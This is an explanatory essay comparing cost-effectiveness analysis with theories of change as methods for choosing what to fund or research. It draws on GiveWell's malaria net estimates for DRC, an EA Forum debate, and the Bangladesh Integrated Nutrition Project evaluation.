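# Cost-effectiveness analysis and theories of change as ways to choose what to fund or research

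## What are the two methods, and why are they set against each other?

Cost-effectiveness analysis and theories of change are two ways of deciding what to fund or research. A cost-effectiveness analysis estimates how much of some outcome a unit of money or effort produces, and people use these estimates to rank their options. A theory of change sets out the causal steps from an action to a goal. Charities and foundations use both, sometimes for the same programme. People set the methods against each other when they have to choose between options as different as malaria prevention and basic research. In such cases, a cost-effectiveness estimate may be little better than a guess, while a theory of change may be persuasive but give no idea of how much good to expect.

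A donor with $55,000 might be deciding between the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). AMF pays for insecticide-treated mosquito nets in countries with malaria. MIRI is a small American non-profit that for most of its existence did mathematical research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers intend. Its staff believe that a very capable unaligned AI system would be an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

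With cost-effectiveness analysis, the donor asks how many deaths the money would prevent in each place. GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends some to donors, estimated in July 2022 that AMF could deliver a net for about $5 and saved a life for every $5,500 on average, according to *Good judgment with numbers*. At that rate, the donor's $55,000 would save about ten lives. Saving one life takes about 1,100 nets, because most people who sleep under a net would have survived without it. To make a similar estimate for MIRI, the donor would need the probability that $55,000 of research changes whether a catastrophe happens, and nobody has measured that.

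A donor using a theory of change asks what has to happen for research to lead to a world safe from AI. Someone must find a result, the result must apply to the systems that companies build, and the people who build them must learn of it and use it. The donor checks whether each step is believable and whether anyone is working on the weakest one. The same exercise works for bed nets. A net has to reach a household, someone has to sleep under it, and the local mosquitoes have to be vulnerable to the insecticide.

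### Cost-effectiveness analysis

Cost-effectiveness analysis comes from economics, particularly health economics. Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site for a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, defines it by the ratio of an intervention's cost to its impact, so a lower figure is better. EA Forum's *Cost-effectiveness* uses benefit per unit of cost, so a higher figure is better, but both ratios give the same ranking. Cost should include everything the intervention uses up, even the interest the money would otherwise have earned. Analysts measure the outcome in its own unit, such as years of healthy life or years in school, whereas in cost-benefit analysis they put a money value on the benefits too.

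A common unit in health is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which combines early death and illness in a single measure of health loss. In its simplest version, a death thirty years early counts as thirty DALYs, and ten years lived with a condition with a severity weight of 0.2 count as two. A donor can use DALYs to compare a malaria programme with one that prevents blindness, which a count of deaths would not allow.

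When the result of a grant is uncertain, the analyst uses its expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose $55,000 of research had one chance in 1,000 of preventing 20,000 deaths and otherwise did nothing. Its expected value would be twenty deaths prevented, twice as many as with the nets. If the chance were one in 10,000, the expected value would be only two deaths prevented, fewer than with the nets, so the decision depends on a probability that the donor has to estimate.

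An estimate should also account for the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the action. If a government would have bought the same nets next month, the donor has mostly saved the government money. What matters to a donor is the marginal effect, which is the effect of the next unit of money or work. GiveWell's $5,500 was an average, and the next net may go to a district with less malaria than the last.

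GiveWell's practice is less mechanical than a single figure suggests, because staff use a good deal of judgement to reach that figure before ranking programmes by it. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* refers to a bar against which staff compare programmes, but also describes how they correct the inputs before relying on the output. For vitamin A supplementation, they shrink the measured treatment effects towards what they consider plausible and check cost estimates against several sources.

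### Theories of change

BetterEvaluation's *Guide to developing milestones* (2023) describes a theory of change, at its most basic, as a statement of the change a group wants to make and the steps involved in making it. A typical one has five parts: the problem, the surrounding conditions and the people involved, the overall goal, the preconditions for reaching it, and the activities the organisation will carry out.

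The idea of a theory of change developed among people who evaluate social programmes. Center for Theory of Change's *TOC Origins* traces it to evaluation models of the late 1950s and to the "logical framework", a chart that links a programme's inputs and activities to its outputs, outcomes and long-term goals. By the 1990s, American foundations were funding large neighbourhood initiatives that worked on schools, health care, social services and economic redevelopment together. Evaluators struggled to assess these initiatives because it was often unclear what each one was supposed to do or how. The Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation, ran a Roundtable on Community Change that studied the problem and published a book on it in 1995.

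The sociologist Carol Weiss, in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, her chapter of that book, proposed that evaluators should set out the assumptions behind a programme in as much detail as possible and then collect data on each. Her example was a job-training scheme for disadvantaged young people. The basic theory is that they lack work habits and skills, so the scheme should teach them both. Weiss broke this into fifteen smaller assumptions. Young people must hear of the training, sign up and keep attending. The trainers must be good. The trainees must absorb what they learn and then look for work. Jobs with adequate pay must exist in the fields the course covers, employers must hire the trainees, and the trainees must stay in those jobs.

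Any of these steps can fail, which Weiss thought explained why such programmes raise participants' employment rate by perhaps 5 to 10 percent at best. One scheme in San Diego won praise because, after two years, about 6 percent more of its participants than of the control group were in work. Part of that gap had faded by the five-year follow-up. Tracking the steps may show a funder why a programme did little, which the final figure alone can't show.

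A link is a causal step together with the assumption it rests on. A theory of change is granular when its links are small enough to check one by one. Weiss's fifteen links are small enough, but "teach them skills and they will find work" is too large a step. *Making predictions of programme success more reliable* (2020), a working paper from a British-funded research consortium on international development, calls one detailed type the "causal-process-tracing theory of change".

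Sharon Rallis, a former president of the American Evaluation Association and a student of Weiss, says the chapter became a classic. Philanthropies, government agencies and the United Nations took up the approach, though the Center for Theory of Change complains that some of what now goes by the name is only a logical framework. Weiss was writing about how to evaluate programmes, but in 2004 the Aspen Roundtable published *Theory of Change as a Tool for Strategic Planning* (Anderson, 2004), on using the approach to decide what to do. A chain of assumptions that helps an evaluator see where a programme broke down will not necessarily help a funder pick the right programme beforehand. Weiss was cautious even about using the approach for evaluation. Only a few large studies had tried it, and she thought it premature to promise much.

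### The exchange in Open Thread #40

Effective altruists have usually favored cost-effectiveness analysis. In *Evidence, cluelessness, and the long term*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2020) listed cost-effectiveness among the movement's basic canons, alongside effectiveness and the value of evidence. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, made a case for relying on theories of change instead in a comment titled "Why I'm skeptical of cost-effectiveness analysis". The member posted it on 10 July 2018 in *Open Thread #40* (Wildeford, 2018), which invited contributions too slight for a full post, after the moderators had said it was not thorough enough to be one.

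The writer was almost certainly Milan Griffes. A reply treats the comment as a summary of the writer's own series on cluelessness (having no justified view on whether an action's total consequences are good or bad), and Griffes wrote that series. Leech (2022), in *Milan Griffes on EA blindspots*, describes him as a former GiveWell employee who left to explore neglected causes and also, as far as Leech could tell, because he took cluelessness unusually seriously. In the thread, he objected that most of an action's effects lie in the far future and can't be believably estimated.

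Several people defended cost-effectiveness estimates. One cited the maxim that measuring something in some way is always better than not measuring it. Another reply, a cruder one, was that making up numbers and using them to decide is sometimes better than making up the decision. Griffes answered that one could also work out a detailed theory of change and use it to guide the choice, which he thought was basically what MIRI did. As far as he knew, MIRI had not used cost-effectiveness analysis to set its research agenda, apart from the very broad argument that extinction would mean losing an astronomical number of future lives. He gave no source for this, and MIRI's own writings are better evidence of how it chose.

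Another commenter could not see the distinction, and added that the most successful forecasters rely on many models rather than a single theory. Griffes replied that cost-effectiveness analysis takes a set of inputs and produces an output, usually a best guess at the cost per outcome. Theoretical reasoning is often in words, produces no such figure, and ends in something like "and so this thing is probably best". He acknowledged that all theoretical reasoning might just be imprecise cost-effectiveness analysis, but said people seem to use quite different mental processes for the two. Even if they do, that doesn't show which process leads to better grants. On forecasters, he said that they work over short periods, whereas he cared about the entire course of the future.

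He also suggested, as a plausible hypothesis, that cost-effectiveness analysis is good for choosing within a field, for instance among ways to reduce world poverty over the next twenty years. For choosing between fields, such as nuclear security and the promotion of empathy, he thought comparing theories of change "probably works better". He pointed out that GiveWell compares programmes within global health and development, and that to his knowledge it had not used cost-effectiveness analysis to pick that field.

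In *The value of cost-effectiveness analysis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) notes that some effective altruists who once dismissed political action for lacking a detailed cost-effectiveness analysis now promote work on the far future that has only a sketchy analysis or none. He asks whether they have found new arguments against the method or changed their minds about old ones. The question is fair, because a funder who requires a numerical estimate from one applicant but accepts a narrative argument from another should explain the difference to both.

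### Numbers, missing steps and common units

Griffes's distinction runs several differences together, and the objection he raised against himself is sound for only one of them.

A theory of change can be turned into a rough cost-effectiveness estimate by putting a probability on each link. If a plan needs five things to happen, each with an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole plan has about a 33 percent chance of success (0.8 multiplied by itself five times). Multiplying that chance by the value of the goal and comparing the result with the cost gives the estimate. *Nailing the basics*, a guide to theories of change on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly recommends that a non-profit use its theory of change as the blueprint for its first cost-effectiveness analysis. Cost-effectiveness estimates also depend on theories of change, since GiveWell's figure for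 nets makes sense only if nets stop bites and fewer bites mean fewer deaths.

Ranking options is harder to equate with finding a missing step, because a funder needs a list of options to rank. Suppose that in Weiss's example the trainees learn everything but no local employer is hiring. Comparing ten training courses by cost per job would show that all ten were poor value. The comparison would not include another option, such as paying employers to hire people, unless someone had first written out the steps from training to employment and noticed which one failed. A researcher choosing what to work on often has a goal but no list of options, and more precise calculations would not produce one.

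Cost-effectiveness analysis needs a common unit to compare two options, but a single theory of change does not, because every step in it serves the same goal. The lack of a common unit counts against Griffes's suggestion about choosing between fields. The donor with $55,000 can compare a theory of change that ends in fewer malaria deaths with one that ends in a lower risk of extinction, and judge which is sounder. The malaria one probably is, but reducing extinction risk is a far larger goal, so the donor still has to decide how much soundness to give up for a larger goal. That is a judgement about expected value, even if nobody writes down a figure. A donor who has already settled on alignment avoids this difficulty, because two alignment research programmes share a goal and can be compared step by step without putting a value on a malaria death.

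## How does a cost-effectiveness analysis reach a number?

GiveWell's figure of $5,500 per life came from a spreadsheet that its staff revise for each country and each grant. One recent version covers Ituri, a province in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) where malaria kills an unusually high share of young children. In August 2025 GiveWell recommended a $9.6 million grant for AMF to deliver 4.4 million nets there, and it later published the main inputs (GiveWell, 2026). An earlier grant had paid for the nets, but the model still uses the full cost of buying and delivering each one, so it counts only the children that $9.6 million would reach if that money had to cover both.

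### From the price of a net to a death averted

The core calculation has five inputs. The range for each input runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so staff expect the true value to fall inside it about half the time.

| Input | Best guess | Range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: cost per child under five reached | $24 | $18–$30 | Measured: budgets and household surveys |
| u: share who would have slept under a net anyway | 24% | 15–32% | Judgment from sparse survey data |
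| y: years of protection | 1.5 | 1.0–1.9 | Measured: studies of how nets wear out |
| m: yearly death rate from malaria without nets | 1.1% | 0.44–1.8% | Modelled from several sources, then adjusted |
| e: reduction in those deaths | 50% | 40–60% | Borrowed: trials in other places |

Dividing $9.6 million by $24 gives 400,000 children. About 24 percent of them would have had a net anyway, which leaves roughly 300,000. The nets protect each of these children for a year and a half. Malaria would otherwise kill about 1.1 percent of them a year, and the nets halve that. The grant therefore averts about 2,500 deaths, at about $3,800 each. The size of the grant cancels out, so the whole calculation fits on one line:

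cost per death averted = C ÷ [(1 − u) × y × m × e] = $24 ÷ (0.76 × 1.5 × 0.011 × 0.50) ≈ $3,800

Most of the work in a cost-effectiveness analysis is estimating the inputs. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) uses four of them to calculate a cost per child in Uganda. Delivering a net cost $4.25, households used 63 percent of the nets, 1.8 people slept under each one, and 17 percent of the population was under five. Dividing $4.25 by the other three figures gives about $22 per child under five.

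Even a measured input can require judgment. An outside group that had modelled net campaigns across DRC thought Ituri should be a low priority, mainly because surveys placed it in the bottom fifth of provinces for net use. GiveWell's staff suspected that the latest survey had reached Ituri just before or during its last campaign, when the old nets had worn out. AMF's monitoring 18 months after a campaign showed a much smaller gap, with 72 percent use in Ituri and 77 percent nationally. To estimate use in Ituri, the staff settled on cutting the national estimate by 15 percent, which gave 62 percent.

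The death rate is harder to establish, because records of what people die of are unreliable where malaria is common. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, which covers the December 2024 grant that bought the nets, describes how staff estimated the rate. They started with the Global Burden of Disease study, which models deaths by cause, and raised its figure for DRC by 10 percent after comparing it with United Nations estimates and other surveys. They then added 26 percent because Ituri has more malaria than the country as a whole. Because they had little trust in the provincial data, they moved its result three-quarters of the way back towards the national average. Finally, they allowed for deaths that malaria helps to cause but the statistics attribute to something else.

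The allowance for indirect deaths matters a good deal. In 2023 GiveWell assumed 0.75 indirect deaths for each direct one. For a much larger grant to AMF in May 2026, covering all of DRC, GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) uses 0.57 and concludes that malaria contributes to 56 percent of deaths before the age of five. It cites in support a study of tissue samples from Sierra Leone, which found that malaria contributed to 43 percent of young children's deaths. GiveWell's method gives 56 percent for Sierra Leone too, so the study confirms that malaria is a major killer, but its lower figure suggests that the method may overstate malaria's share of deaths.

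### Trial evidence and how far it carries

GiveWell bases its estimate of the effect of nets mainly on a 2018 review that pooled 23 randomised trials and found that distributing nets cut malaria cases by 45 percent. GiveWell needs to estimate the effect on deaths among children who sleep under a net today. Some people in the trials presumably did not use their nets, so the effect on users should be greater than 45 percent. But many mosquitoes have since become resistant to the insecticide, so GiveWell reduced the estimate in its 2023 model by between 5 and 30 percent, depending on the place and the type of net.

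GiveWell has since tried to check the effect in DRC. Campaigns reach the provinces at different times, so staff compared children born just after a campaign with children born just before one. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* says campaigns "significantly reduced" malaria infections and lowered the overall risk of child death. The detailed results in GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* are less decisive. Children born in the year after a campaign had 16 percent lower mortality, close to the model's prediction of at most about 14 percent. But the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.3, so that result alone could be due to chance. The evidence was stronger when staff tested all the groups born after a campaign together. An independent researcher has repeated the analysis, and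 GiveWell was still reviewing the results in August 2026.

Trial results for some programmes need a much larger correction than those for nets. Trials of vitamin A supplements found that they cut young children's risk of death by 19 percent on average, but GiveWell expects a reduction of only 1 to 11 percent in the places it now models. A funder who put the trial result straight into the formula would overstate the benefit by at least 70 percent.

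GiveWell applies a separate discount when studies are weak. Children who avoid malaria may earn more as adults, and two studies of historical eradication campaigns in the Americas and India found this effect. In 2023 GiveWell cut the studies' combined estimate by 70 percent because it doubted the quality of the evidence. After further adjustments, GiveWell estimated in its December 2024 model that averting a case of childhood malaria raises adult income by 0.6 percent for 40 years. Income gains account for 21 percent of the benefits in the Ituri model, although no study has followed children in Ituri long enough to test for them.

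### Older people, lost nets and other funders

The $3,800 figure is based only on deaths averted among children under five. The published percentages imply that nets also avert about 1,100 deaths among older people. Including those would lower the cost to about $2,700 per death averted.

GiveWell then makes deductions, the largest of which is 25 percent for factors specific to AMF and this campaign. Ituri is insecure, which limits in-person monitoring, so nets may go missing without anyone noticing.

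Another deduction allows for "funging", GiveWell's word for the chance that its money replaces someone else's. The main alternative funder was the Global Fund, a large international funder of malaria programmes, which was short of money after the United States cut its foreign aid. GiveWell put the chance that anyone else would pay for the Ituri campaign at 5 percent, down from 15 percent when it bought the nets. The deduction is slightly smaller, 4 percent, because a funder that GiveWell displaces would spend its money on something else useful. In Uganda in 2023, the same deduction was 32 percent.

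These deductions, and a further 1 percent for effects on other organisations' spending, raise the cost again to nearly $3,800. GiveWell's final figure is $3,700 per life saved, and the difference is probably due to rounding. The first and last figures are close only because the deaths averted among older people happen to offset the deductions.

### Putting deaths, illness and income in one unit

A cost per life saved leaves out illness and extra income. GiveWell includes them by using moral weights, the values it assigns to different outcomes. GiveWell (2025) sets the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year at 1. On that scale, preventing a year of healthy life lost to disability is worth 2.3. The value of preventing a death depends on the person's age and is 84 for a newborn, 134 for a five-year-old and 12 for someone over 80.

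Suppose one programme prevents 100 deaths among one-year-olds, at 127 units each, for a total of 12,700 units. Another corrects clubfoot in both feet for 100 children. GiveWell gives the condition a severity weight of 0.237, so over 50 years the treatment is worth 100 × 0.237 × 50 × 2.3, or about 2,700 units. If the two programmes cost the same, the first does nearly five times as much good on these weights.

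GiveWell values income gains by multiplying the change in the natural logarithm of consumption by 1.44, so doubling a person's consumption for a year is worth 1 unit. A given percentage gain counts the same for a poor person as for a richer one. Raising income by 0.6 percent for 40 years is worth about a third of a unit before discounting future gains.

No study could show that 134 is correct. In early 2019 GiveWell based its weights on staff members' own values, using 48 for a child's death and 85 for an adult's. It then paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey about 2,000 poor people in Ghana and Kenya, who valued saving lives more highly relative to income than the staff did, and young children's lives more highly than adults'. GiveWell moved both weights to 100, then adjusted them by age using a survey of about 70 of its largest donors. According to IDinsight's *Advancing the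 measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, many respondents in Ghana and Kenya chose to save one more life however many cash transfers the interviewer offered instead. GiveWell calls its approach unsatisfactory and commissioned new studies in 2025.

GiveWell's net models have used a weight of 116 for a malaria death under age five and 73 for one above that age. Using the 2019 staff weights instead would lower the estimated value of the Ituri grant by about a third.

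### From units to a funding decision

GiveWell compares every programme with a benchmark, the good done by giving cash to people who live on $2.15 a day. It estimates this at about 0.003 units per dollar, so one unit costs roughly $300. Averting children's deaths in Ituri produces 116 units for every $3,800, nine times as much per dollar as the benchmark.

Those deaths make up 63 percent of the modelled benefits, so adding the benefits for older people and income raises the multiple to about 14. GiveWell then adds 53 percent for benefits and downsides outside the main calculation and makes the deductions for AMF and other funders. The result is 16 times the benchmark. The 53 percent adjustment is near the bottom of the table, where it is easy to overlook, but without it the multiple would be about 10.

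A campaign in Ondo, a Nigerian state, has the same final multiple. But GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium* (2025) puts the cost per young child's death averted there at about $6,300 before adjustments, compared with $3,800 in Ituri. The multiples match because more than half of Ondo's benefits come from helping older people and raising later income. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates far fewer malaria deaths among older people than GiveWell's source does. If the WHO is right, Ondo's multiple is too high. A donor who cares mainly about young children, or who doubts the income studies, has good reason to prefer Ituri.

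The benchmark, though described in terms of cash, is also lower than GiveWell's current estimate of how cost-effective cash transfers are. It was originally GiveWell's estimate for GiveDirectly, a charity that gives money to poor households. GiveDirectly (2024) reports that GiveWell raised that estimate three- to fourfold after reviewing new evidence on local economies, consumption and child mortality. GiveWell kept the old value as its benchmark so that its past results would remain comparable. On GiveWell's current figures, a programme at 16 times the benchmark is only four or five times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly's cash transfers.

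The funding bar is the lowest multiple at which GiveWell will usually make a grant. GiveWell sets the bar so that it can fund everything it finds above it, and lowered it from 8 to 6 in 2026 because it expected to have more money. The right bar therefore depends on what else a funder could buy. Coefficient Giving, which supplied most of the money for the May 2026 grant, wants its own bar to match GiveWell's, because if one bar were higher, moving money to the funder with the higher bar would do more good for the same total spending.

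GiveWell's latest vitamin A grant scored 25 and nets scored 16, but this doesn't clearly make vitamin A the better choice. Staff call the figures extremely rough and use them mainly to check whether a programme is above the bar. When the estimates are close, they give more weight to factors such as an organisation's track record.

### How far the answer moves

The best guess of $3,800 is a point estimate, based on a single value for each input. Changing the death rate and the years of protection to the ends of GiveWell's ranges gives very different results. In the table below, the multiples for single changes are GiveWell's, and the other figures are calculated from the formula.

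| Inputs | Cost per under-five death, before adjustments | Multiple of benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | $3,800 | 16 |
| Death rate 0.44% | $9,600 | 6 |
| Death rate 1.8% | $2,300 | 25 |
| Protection lasts 1.0 year | $5,700 | 11 |
| Protection lasts 1.9 years | $3,000 | 21 |
| Both low | $14,400 | about 4 |
| Both high | $1,800 | about 32 |

The death rate matters more because staff are much less sure of it. GiveWell would learn more about this grant from a better survey of child deaths than from a more exact price for nets.

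Changing one input at a time shows which inputs matter, but it doesn't give a range for the final answer. Setting all five inputs to their pessimistic ends would give a much worse result than is likely. If the inputs are independent, the chance that all five fall in their worst quarter is about one in a thousand.

To account for uncertain inputs, a simulation gives each one a probability distribution instead of a single value. A computer draws one value from each distribution, runs the formula, records the result and repeats the process thousands of times. The spread of results shows how likely each cost is, provided the distributions are sensible.

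The Ituri ranges are enough for a rough simulation. If the inputs are independent and each follows a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve that allows only positive values, half of the results lie between about $2,200 and $11,900 per young child's death averted, with a median near $5,100. The median is above GiveWell's $3,800 mainly because a lognormal curve through GiveWell's range puts the typical death rate at 0.9 percent instead of 1.1. An ordinary bell curve would keep it at 1.1 percent but would include a sizeable chance of a negative death rate. A simulation therefore adds a judgment about the shape of each curve, and its ranges are no more objective than the staff opinions they are based on.

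When a programme's effect is uncertain, the analysis should average lives saved per dollar rather than cost per life saved. Suppose $10,000 is equally likely to save one life or nine. The expected value is five lives, or $2,000 per life. Averaging the two costs per life, $10,000 and about $1,100, gives more than $5,500, which would make the programme look much worse than it is.

GiveWell's best guess for the May 2026 grant was 16 times the benchmark, and its sensitivity analysis put the 25th percentile at 5.4 times and the 75th at 20.8. The bar is 6 times the benchmark, which implies a little over a one in four chance that the grant falls short. This risk seems acceptable, since a grant at 5.4 times the benchmark would still do a lot of good.

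### What the next dollar buys

The May 2026 grant also shows why a donor needs the marginal figure, which allows for what would have happened without the grant. The grant provides $276 million, mainly to buy 92 million nets, or $3 a net. But GiveWell expects it to get only 46 million additional nets to people, at $6 each. The Global Fund would otherwise have spent about $115 million buying and delivering nets in DRC, and can now spend that money delivering the nets that AMF buys. Crediting the grant with all 92 million nets would make it look twice as cost-effective as GiveWell thinks it is.

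The benefit of another net also depends on how many people already have one. About $54 million of the grant is for a second campaign in up to five provinces, two years after the first. GiveWell found that more than 80 percent of children under one slept under a net just after a campaign, about 50 percent did after two years, and about 20 percent did after three. A second campaign at two years will therefore give some new nets to families whose old ones still work. GiveWell chose provinces with a lot of malaria, where protecting each additional child does more good.

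Dividing the donor's $55,000 by $3,700 gives about fifteen lives saved, but the Ituri campaign is already funded, so the donation would go to whatever AMF funds next. *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point about the larger grant. AMF's work in DRC, at about 16 times the benchmark, is now fully funded, and the post suggests that the next project might be less cost-effective, perhaps 12 times the benchmark, which would still be double GiveWell's bar. The 12 is only an illustration, and the donor would need a new estimate for the next campaign.

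## How does a theory of change lead to a choice?

GiveWell could estimate the cost of averting a death with malaria nets because researchers had already worked out the steps from a net to a death averted. A funder who has only a goal must first work out the steps that lead to it. If one step turns out to be missing or weak, or nobody is working on it, the funder can choose to work on that step, test it or give up the plan.

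### Working backwards from the goal

Ambitious Impact, which researches ideas for new charities, sets out a procedure in its training guide. The researcher first learns how the problem arises in the place concerned. The researcher then does backward mapping, which means writing down the goal and asking what must be true before it can happen, then asking the same of each answer until the answers are things an organisation can do. For example, if the goal is fewer measles deaths, children must be immune, so someone must vaccinate them. For that, parents must bring them to a clinic, and the clinic must be open and have vaccine in stock.

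The guide describes a founder who assumes that parents don't know the value of vaccines. If the parents already want vaccines but the clinic is always closed, an information campaign will achieve nothing. Backward mapping makes this mistake less likely because the closed clinic comes up before anyone has settled on a campaign. *Nailing the basics* similarly argues that starting with the goal reduces bias, because people who start with an activity look for evidence that it works instead of asking which activity the evidence favours. Backward mapping only partly prevents this, since someone who already wants to run a campaign can map backwards until they arrive at one.

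Next, the researcher writes down the assumption behind each link, any evidence for it and how confident they are in it. Where there is no evidence, they choose an indicator to measure later, such as the number of days a month the clinic opens. They should also name who acts at each step. If the chart shows that parents bring the children, for example, a reader can ask why they might not.

The researcher can now look for missing or weak links. A link is missing if the plan leaves out a step that the goal requires, and weak if the plan includes the step but the activity meant to achieve it doesn't work. The weakest link isn't always the best one to fund, because another organisation may already be working on it or nobody may know how to fix it.

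### Splitting a vague link

One of the guide's examples is a charity that campaigns for limits on salt in food. A careless theory of change might have a single link in which the government "introduces and enforces" a limit and people's health improves. The table splits that link into separate steps, with estimates from the guide and checks that a charity could make.

| Step | Possible check | Estimate |
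|---|---|---|
| The government adopts a limit | Read the law | Campaigns succeed about 15% of the time |
| Food companies expect enforcement | Interview companies, count inspections | Roughly even odds, varying by country |
| Companies change their recipes, with technical help | Ask for the new recipes | 55–80% |
| The food contains less salt | Test samples from shops | 80–95% |
| People eat less salt | Survey diets | No figure |
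| Fewer people have strokes and heart attacks | Study health records | No figure |

The word "enforces" made it easy to overlook a step that may well fail. Listing that step separately also suggests that the charity could help the government set up food testing, which the researchers thought a new organisation could probably do. A charity that expected its work to end with the new law would not have budgeted for this.

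Small steps also let the charity find out sooner whether the plan is working. It could test food from shops within a year or so of the law, long before deaths from stroke would fall. Even if deaths did fall, it would be hard to tell whether the law was the cause. In England, stroke deaths fell by 42 percent between 2003 and 2011 while people were eating less salt, but people were also smoking less.

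Researchers can stop splitting a theory of change into smaller steps when another step wouldn't change what anyone checks or does. Ambitious Impact warns them against making an "arrow jungle" that nobody can follow.

### The Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project

In the early 1990s, about two-thirds of Bangladeshi children under five were underweight. In 1995 the World Bank approved funding for a nutrition project that would cost about $67 million. Roughly half the money went to work in villages, where local women weighed children under two each month, gave extra food to those growing poorly, and taught mothers about feeding. Pregnant women also received food and advice. The project aimed to cut severe malnutrition by 40 percent and moderate malnutrition by 25 percent.

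World Bank staff believed that feeding habits caused malnutrition at least as much as poverty did. They saw the food mainly as a demonstration and expected most of the benefit to come from the teaching. A Bank study ten years earlier had called malnutrition in Bangladesh essentially a problem of poverty and rural employment, but the new project followed one in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that the Bank considered a success. According to the Bank's *Project Performance Assessment Report Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005), the project's design document referred to mothers 35 times and to husbands and mothers-in-law once each.

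The World Bank's *Maintaining Momentum to 2015?* (2005) includes an evaluation that Howard White led for the Bank's independent evaluation department. The project had surveyed families before it began, midway through and at the end, but its comparison group was too small, so White's team used propensity score matching to build a new one from a national nutrition survey. This method uses each child's recorded characteristics to estimate how likely the child was to live in a project area, then compares children inside and outside the project whose likelihoods were similar. White and Masset's journal article on the same evaluation, *Assessing interventions to improve child nutrition* (2007), also compared the two groups' changes over time. Neither technique can correct for something unrecorded that affected only one group during the project.

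At the midpoint, children in the project were slightly better nourished, by just over 0.1 standard deviations on each of three measures of height and weight. By the end, the differences were smaller and mostly not statistically significant. The project had reduced malnutrition by at most 5 percent. Its own monitoring had shown large falls in severe malnutrition, but nutrition was improving across the country as harvests and incomes grew and rice became cheaper. White (2009), in *Theory-Based Impact Evaluation*, wrote that the project had no impact, a stronger claim than the 2005 figures support.

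To find out why the effect was so small, the team tested the links one by one.

| Link | Finding |
|---|---|
| Mothers bring their children for weighing | Over 90% of children came at least sometimes |
| Workers teach the mothers | Over a third of mothers whose children received food had had no nutrition advice |
| Mothers learn the advice | Women who took full part were 10–23% more likely to know a given piece of it |
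| Mothers act on the advice | 94% knew to avoid hard work in pregnancy, but 53% did so |
| The right children receive food | About 70% of eligible children did not |
| The food adds to what people already eat | 32% of women shared theirs, and others ate it in place of a meal |
| Women gain weight in pregnancy and have heavier babies | Women gained about 1 kg more, and babies weighed perhaps 20–80 g more |

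Attendance was excellent, so anyone who checked only the first link would have thought the project was going well. White's team identified two missing links. The project concentrated on weight gain during pregnancy, although a woman's weight before pregnancy has more effect on the baby's weight. It also largely ignored husbands and mothers-in-law. Only one woman in five made decisions alone about her own and her children's health, and among women living with a mother-in-law it was one in ten. Men did the shopping, so a mother could learn what her child should eat and still be unable to buy it.

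White got the idea of looking at mothers-in-law from anthropologists' work on Bangladesh. His team used the survey's lists of household members to identify the women who lived with their mother-in-law. In one focus group, women said they might follow the project's advice once their mothers-in-law had died.

Judging by the statistics, the mothers-in-law were only part of the problem. The main reason women didn't follow advice was a lack of money and time. Living with a mother-in-law reduced attendance mostly in two conservative subdistricts, and attendance was high overall. The team also found only weak evidence that the teaching had improved children's nutrition. Persuading mothers-in-law might therefore have helped less than the focus group suggests, and the evaluation didn't test this approach.

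The feeding programme had a different problem, in how it selected children. Over 40 percent of the children enrolled for feeding were not malnourished, while the extra food did most for those who were severely malnourished. When researchers showed ten of the village workers four growth charts, none of them could pick out the child who was growing normally. The admission rules also let in children whose growth had slowed, even if they were well nourished. Better training and stricter rules therefore look more promising than more teaching for mothers.

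The Bank had decided to expand the project nationally in 1998, before a thorough evaluation. White says the successor used the same model, was in trouble within three years and closed early. That is a little unfair to its managers, who, according to the World Bank assessment, had changed the rules for feeding children and were trying again to reach other family members. But the evaluators had recommended further changes, and the successor's completion report made very similar recommendations two years later.

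### When the product is a finding

*Nailing the basics* applies the method to a research organisation whose unstated plan is to review the literature, find useful insights and publish them. The plan ends before anyone is better off. In one young charity's improved version, the charity also tells particular people and organisations about its findings, which leads to grants, new projects and hires, and finally to happier lives. *Nailing the basics* points out that this version still omits some steps in the middle, since an organisation that receives a finding must also understand it, value it and use it.

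Suppose a researcher wants to improve a foundation's grants to schools. Working backwards from that goal, the researcher can see that someone at the foundation must be able to change the grants, be unsure which schools to support, and see the finding before the budget is final. That person must also trust the finding more than what they already believe. The researcher can ask about most of this before starting. If no result would change the grants, the researcher should choose another question or another audience.

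The Bangladesh project commissioned eighteen studies from a research centre. The World Bank assessment found no evidence that they had influenced how the project ran, and the Bank's nutrition staff at the time did not seem to know what was in them. But the project's completion report says that the lessons helped in designing the successor project.

White's evaluation failed at a later link. The Bank's nutrition team had argued over the findings, didn't accept them, and afterwards published a document that presented the project as a success. Sending the eighteen studies to the right people might have helped, but the nutrition team already had White's results.

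A farming programme in Kenya had a simpler problem, according to White. It paid for research that advisers were supposed to pass on to farmers, but the results never reached the advisers. The advisers kept recommending practices that most farmers had adopted long before, and the programme had no effect on yields. More research would not have helped until the research stations got their results to the advisers.

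### What the chain leaves out

In Bangladesh, testing the links in the theory of change revealed that workers who couldn't read the charts were a bottleneck, and it provided a cheap way to check whether training had fixed the problem. It also gave the Bank a reason to stop part of the work, because extra weight gained in pregnancy did little for most babies. The tests could not show whether the project would be worth its cost once it was fixed.

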